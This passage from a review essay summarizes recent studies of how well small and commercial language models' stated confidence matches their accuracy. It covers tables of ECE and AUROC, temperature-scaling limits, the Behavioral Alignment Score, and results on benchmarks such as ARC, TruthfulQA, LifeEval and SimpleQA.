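*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested whether the same thing happens with the confidence models state in their chosen answers. It covered eleven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered questions from ARC-Challenge and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, giving an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100.

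The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests. Larger models were more accurate in every family, and ECE fell with size in all but one step (from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters in Qwen2.5 on ARC). Shen concludes that accuracy climbs towards a fixed level of confidence, and that larger models don't become more cautious. Here are the smallest and largest models in each family:

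| Model | ARC: accuracy | ARC: ECE | ARC: AUROC | TruthfulQA: accuracy | TruthfulQA: ECE | TruthfulQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 26.4% | 0.546 | 0.531 | 24.8% | 0.539 | 0.503 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 75.8% | 0.164 | 0.538 | 50.7% | 0.401 | 0.519 |
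| Gemma 3, 1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.516 | 23.7% | 0.675 | 0.489 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.509 | 67.1% | 0.262 | 0.640 |

The problem is clearest in the Llama models on ARC. From the smaller model to the larger one, accuracy nearly tripled and calibration error (ECE) fell by 70%, but AUROC only rose from 0.531 to 0.538, so the larger model's confidence still barely separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

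As model size increased, Qwen2.5's AUROC rose from about chance to 0.655 on ARC and 0.629 on TruthfulQA. Gemma 3 improved to a similar level, but only on TruthfulQA. So size can help post-trained models recognize their errors, but not reliably in these families, and an AUROC of 0.65 is still low.

Shen also found that the right option came first in all 817 questions in this version of TruthfulQA, so a model that always chose A would have scored 100%. The study shuffled the options before testing. Without shuffling, a small model that tends to choose the first option could look both accurate and well calibrated.

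The best temperature differed greatly between the two tests. For Qwen2.5 7B, it was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, so a stated confidence of 90% becomes about 91% on ARC but 56% on TruthfulQA. For Gemma 3 4B, it was 3.24 on ARC and 57.8 on TruthfulQA. Fitting one temperature per test and using it for every model hardly helped either. The average ECE was 0.155, compared with 0.157 for a single temperature across both tests and 0.072 for a separate temperature for each model on each test.

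For the smallest models, no temperature could work. Dividing the logit of a stated confidence by $T$ moves it towards 50% but never past it. If a model always states more than 50% and its accuracy $a$ is below 50%, then

$$\text{ECE} > \tfrac{1}{2} - a$$

whatever the temperature. Qwen2.5 0.5B got 22.4% of TruthfulQA right, so its ECE had to stay above 0.276, and the best temperature brought it to 0.283. Eight of the 22 combinations of model and test ran into this limit, all with models of 3 billion parameters or fewer. Platt scaling, which also adds a constant to the logit, avoids the limit. On ARC, it reduced Gemma 3 1B's ECE to 0.030, compared with 0.262 for temperature scaling. The AUROC stayed at 0.516.

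To test whether stated confidence is useful in practice, Shen looked for a confidence threshold above which a model could answer alone with an error rate below 20%, at 95% statistical confidence. Only three combinations of model and test passed, all with the two largest Qwen models. On ARC, the 14-billion-parameter model could answer 99.8% of the questions with 8.1% errors, so it passed because it was accurate, and its confidence scores hardly mattered. On TruthfulQA, its confidence scores did help to pick out safer answers. It could answer only 43.6% of the questions, but its error rate on those was 14.2%, against 21.5% overall. No model passed at a limit of 10%, partly because 200 questions with known answers are too few to guarantee such a low error rate.

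### From avoided questions to wrong answers

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about size and post-training, but this earlier study didn't measure confidence. It sorted answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. An avoidant answer could be a refusal, an admission of ignorance or text that didn't answer the question.

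The study covered 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The questions involved addition, anagrams, nearby cities, science and practical tasks such as reformatting data. Each question was phrased in 15 ways, and surveys provided a scale of how hard the questions seemed to people.

Post-trained models gave more correct answers than base models, but they also gave more incorrect ones, because they avoided far fewer questions. In GPT-4, avoidance almost disappeared. Zhou and colleagues also calculated the share of failures that were wrong answers instead of avoided ones. If $i$ is the proportion of incorrect answers and $a$ the proportion of avoidant ones, this is

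$$\frac{i}{a+i}$$

The share rose strongly as models grew. Models also didn't generally decline harder questions more often, as they would if they declined the ones they were likely to get wrong. In a separate survey, people who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones as correct, even on questions they could recognize as hard.

This doesn't show that self-assessment got worse. The base models' avoidance was mostly text that couldn't be read as an answer, which is a failure to follow the task rather than a sign of doubt. Post-trained models more often said they didn't know, but not consistently, and not often enough to offset the overall fall in avoidance. A model that answers every question can also be perfectly calibrated if it states low confidence in its guesses, but the study didn't ask models to state their confidence. The results fit better with training that rewards attempting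 an answer over admitting ignorance. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers had usually penalized hedged answers.

Researchers who commented in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) mostly praised the study but thought it was already dated. Andreas Kaltenbrunner pointed out that it left out OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, and that few people use language models for anagrams or addition. Pablo Haya expected the conclusions to extend to GPT-4o and Llama 3, but not necessarily to o1. He tried some of the study's example prompts on o1-preview and saw a significant improvement where GPT-4 had failed. His test suggests that o1-preview gives better answers, but it doesn't show whether the model is more likely to decline questions it can't answer.

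In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples in which o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B still had the same problems, including failing to decline tasks beyond their ability. They describe the examples as anecdotal, so the examples show that the problems persisted but not how common they were.

### Overconfident on hard tests, underconfident on easy ones

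In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) measured the stated confidence of eleven models on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The models tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from the law school admission test (LSAT) but underconfident on the easier SciQ questions and on reading questions from the SAT.

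One of the six sets, LifeEval, varies difficulty while keeping the type of question the same. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that this guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the actual probability for any guess. The models' average confidence was 34.2% for the 1-year range, where the actual probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where the actual probability was 92.0%.

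Psychologists have found the same "hard-easy effect" in people. Michael and colleagues attribute it to noisy confidence, which responds less to difficulty than accuracy does. The effect complicates comparisons between generations of models, because a fixed test becomes easier as models improve. Overconfident models can become better calibrated and then underconfident without any change in how they judge themselves.

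Their results include a comparison by size and two comparisons between older and newer models from the same company:

| Question set | ECE, Llama 3.1 8B → 70B | ECE, Claude Sonnet 3.7 → 4 | ECE, GPT-4o → o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (true or false) | 0.17 → 0.12 | 0.12 → 0.08 | 0.08 → 0.04 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.05 → 0.04 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.05 → 0.15 |
| LSAT logic puzzles | 0.57 → 0.52 | 0.39 → 0.33 | 0.50 → 0.15 |
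| SAT reading | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.14 → 0.17 | 0.15 → 0.22 |
| HaluEval (judging a given answer) | 0.20 → 0.14 | 0.08 → 0.45 | 0.24 → 0.02 |
| LifeEval | 0.14 → 0.19 | 0.04 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.03 |

The larger Llama model had a lower ECE on five of the six sets, but its average confidence on the logic puzzles, SAT reading and SciQ was within a point of the smaller model's. On those three, ECE improved almost entirely because the larger model was more accurate.

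The newer commercial models weren't consistently better either. On the logic puzzles, accuracy rose from 36% in GPT-4o to 97% in o3, while average confidence moved only from 86% to 82%. ECE fell from 0.50 to 0.15, and overconfidence turned into underconfidence. On SAT reading, o3 got 98% right with an average confidence of 76%, so more recent training doesn't always push stated confidence towards 100%. (The two sets contained only 86 and 173 questions after the researchers removed those that some model hadn't answered in a usable form. They also removed 54 replies such as "maybe" and "I'm not sure", which may have been some of the more honest ones.)

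HaluEval is useful because every model judged the same answers, 52% of which were right. o3 stated an average confidence of 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 stated 96%, up from 60% for Sonnet 3.7. The instructions told the models that the answers were their own earlier ones and that they must not change them. Sonnet 4 may have taken this more literally than Sonnet 3.7 did, in which case its result reflects its confidence in supposed past answers more than its ability to detect false ones.

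LifeEval provides better evidence of progress. Five models sold as reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, against 0.150 for six ordinary chat models. The reasoning models' stated confidence also followed the actual probability much more closely, with an average correlation of 0.94, against 0.48 for the chat models. Higher accuracy can't explain these differences, because the reasoning models' guesses were only slightly better, with an average score of 54.2% against 52.8%, where the best possible was 56.8%.

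Some of the models may have memorized the life tables. An automated check found strong signs of this in 71% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 72% of those from DeepSeek-R1, but in almost none from the two Claude Sonnet models, which still had low ECEs of 0.04 and 0.06. Memorization therefore probably doesn't fully explain the good calibration, although the check was done by Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models under test. A more basic limitation is that LifeEval tests knowledge of the spread of human lifespans, so a model can do well without knowing anything about its own reliability.

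### Commercial models on facts they don't know

Commercial models are much worse calibrated on questions about obscure facts. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, asked twelve open and commercial models to answer questions on obscure facts (SimpleQA), medical exams (MedQA) and competition mathematics (AIME), and to state their confidence in each answer. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.026 to 0.142 on MedQA and from 0.490 to 0.842 on SimpleQA.

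They propose a new measure, the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), based on what happens if people use a model's confidence to decide whether to accept its answers. Suppose someone accepts an answer only if the stated confidence $s$ is at least $t$. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs $t/(1-t)$, and a rejected one is worth 0. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

$$\text{BAS} = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the answer is right} \\ s + \ln(1-s) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

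At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.90 and a wrong one scores −1.40. At 99%, a wrong answer scores −3.62. If an answer has a true chance $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $s$, the expected score is $s + (1-p)\ln(1-s)$. This is highest when $s = p$, so a model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. A model that always states 0% scores 0, because nobody acts on its answers.

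All twelve models scored above 0 on the medical exams and below 0 on SimpleQA. On SimpleQA's obscure facts, people would have done better to ignore the models than to trust their stated confidence. Asking for three guesses, each with a probability, raised the SimpleQA scores of all five models tested this way, but none reached 0.

Wu and colleagues conclude that larger and more accurate models generally have more reliable confidence. Their SimpleQA results support this only weakly. In the table, average confidence is accuracy plus ECE. AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the average error rate as one accepts more and more answers, starting with the most confident. If confidence carried no information, AURC would equal the overall error rate, so the last column shows how far below that rate it fell:

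| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence | Error rate minus AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 10.9% | 0.826 | 94% | 0.00 |
| Mistral Medium | 20.2% | 0.688 | 89% | 0.06 |
| Mistral Large | 28.7% | 0.642 | 93% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.9% | 0.842 | 93% | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 21.4% | 0.705 | 92% | 0.03 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 19.6% | 0.608 | 80% | 0.09 |
| Grok-3 | 32.9% | 0.601 | 93% | 0.02 |
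| GPT-oss 120B | 12.0% | 0.585 | 71% | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.9% | 0.527 | 83% | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.6% | 0.490 | 67% | 0.07 |

From Mistral Small to Mistral Large, accuracy rose by 18 percentage points and ECE fell by 0.18, while average confidence stayed at around 90%. GPT-4o's advantage over GPT-4o mini also matches its higher accuracy. Grok-3 was much more accurate than Grok-3 Mini but also more confident, so its ECE was about the same. Its ranking of answers was apparently worse.

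GPT-oss and the two DeepSeek models stated lower confidence on average than the other models in the table. These three and Grok-3 Mini also ranked their answers better than the rest did. The AURCs' margins of error are 0.03 to 0.04, so the order within this group of four means little. But DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, and its result fits the advantage of reasoning models on LifeEval.

Correcting the scale of the confidence scores doesn't make them much more useful. On SimpleQA, Wu and colleagues used questions with known answers to fit a rising curve from stated confidence to accuracy. For Llama 3.3 70B, this cut ECE from 0.681 to 0.015 and raised BAS from −2.97 to 0.024. But a model with the same 19.4% accuracy would get a BAS of 0.020 by reporting 19.4% confidence on every question. The other four corrected models also ended up within 0.01 of the BAS they would get from constant confidence,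 so the models' stated confidence contained almost no usable information about which obscure facts they had got right.

These errors are probably larger than people would see in ordinary use. SimpleQA's deliberately hard questions lower accuracy without necessarily lowering confidence, and they may be particularly unfair to GPT-4o, one of the models used to select them. (The exact values are uncertain too, since the study gives GPT-4o mini's uncorrected ECE as 0.842 in one place and 0.886 in another.)

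None of these comparisons can show whether size or training made a commercial model better or worse at judging itself. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's parameter count, and Anthropic hasn't published those of its Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4 may differ from Sonnet 3.7 in size, pretraining data and every stage of post-training, so its higher confidence on HaluEval could have come from any of them. The results also don't cover the companies' current flagship models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the more recent GPT-5.2, but they reported only the change in its calibration between the two chat positions, not how well calibrated it was in either.
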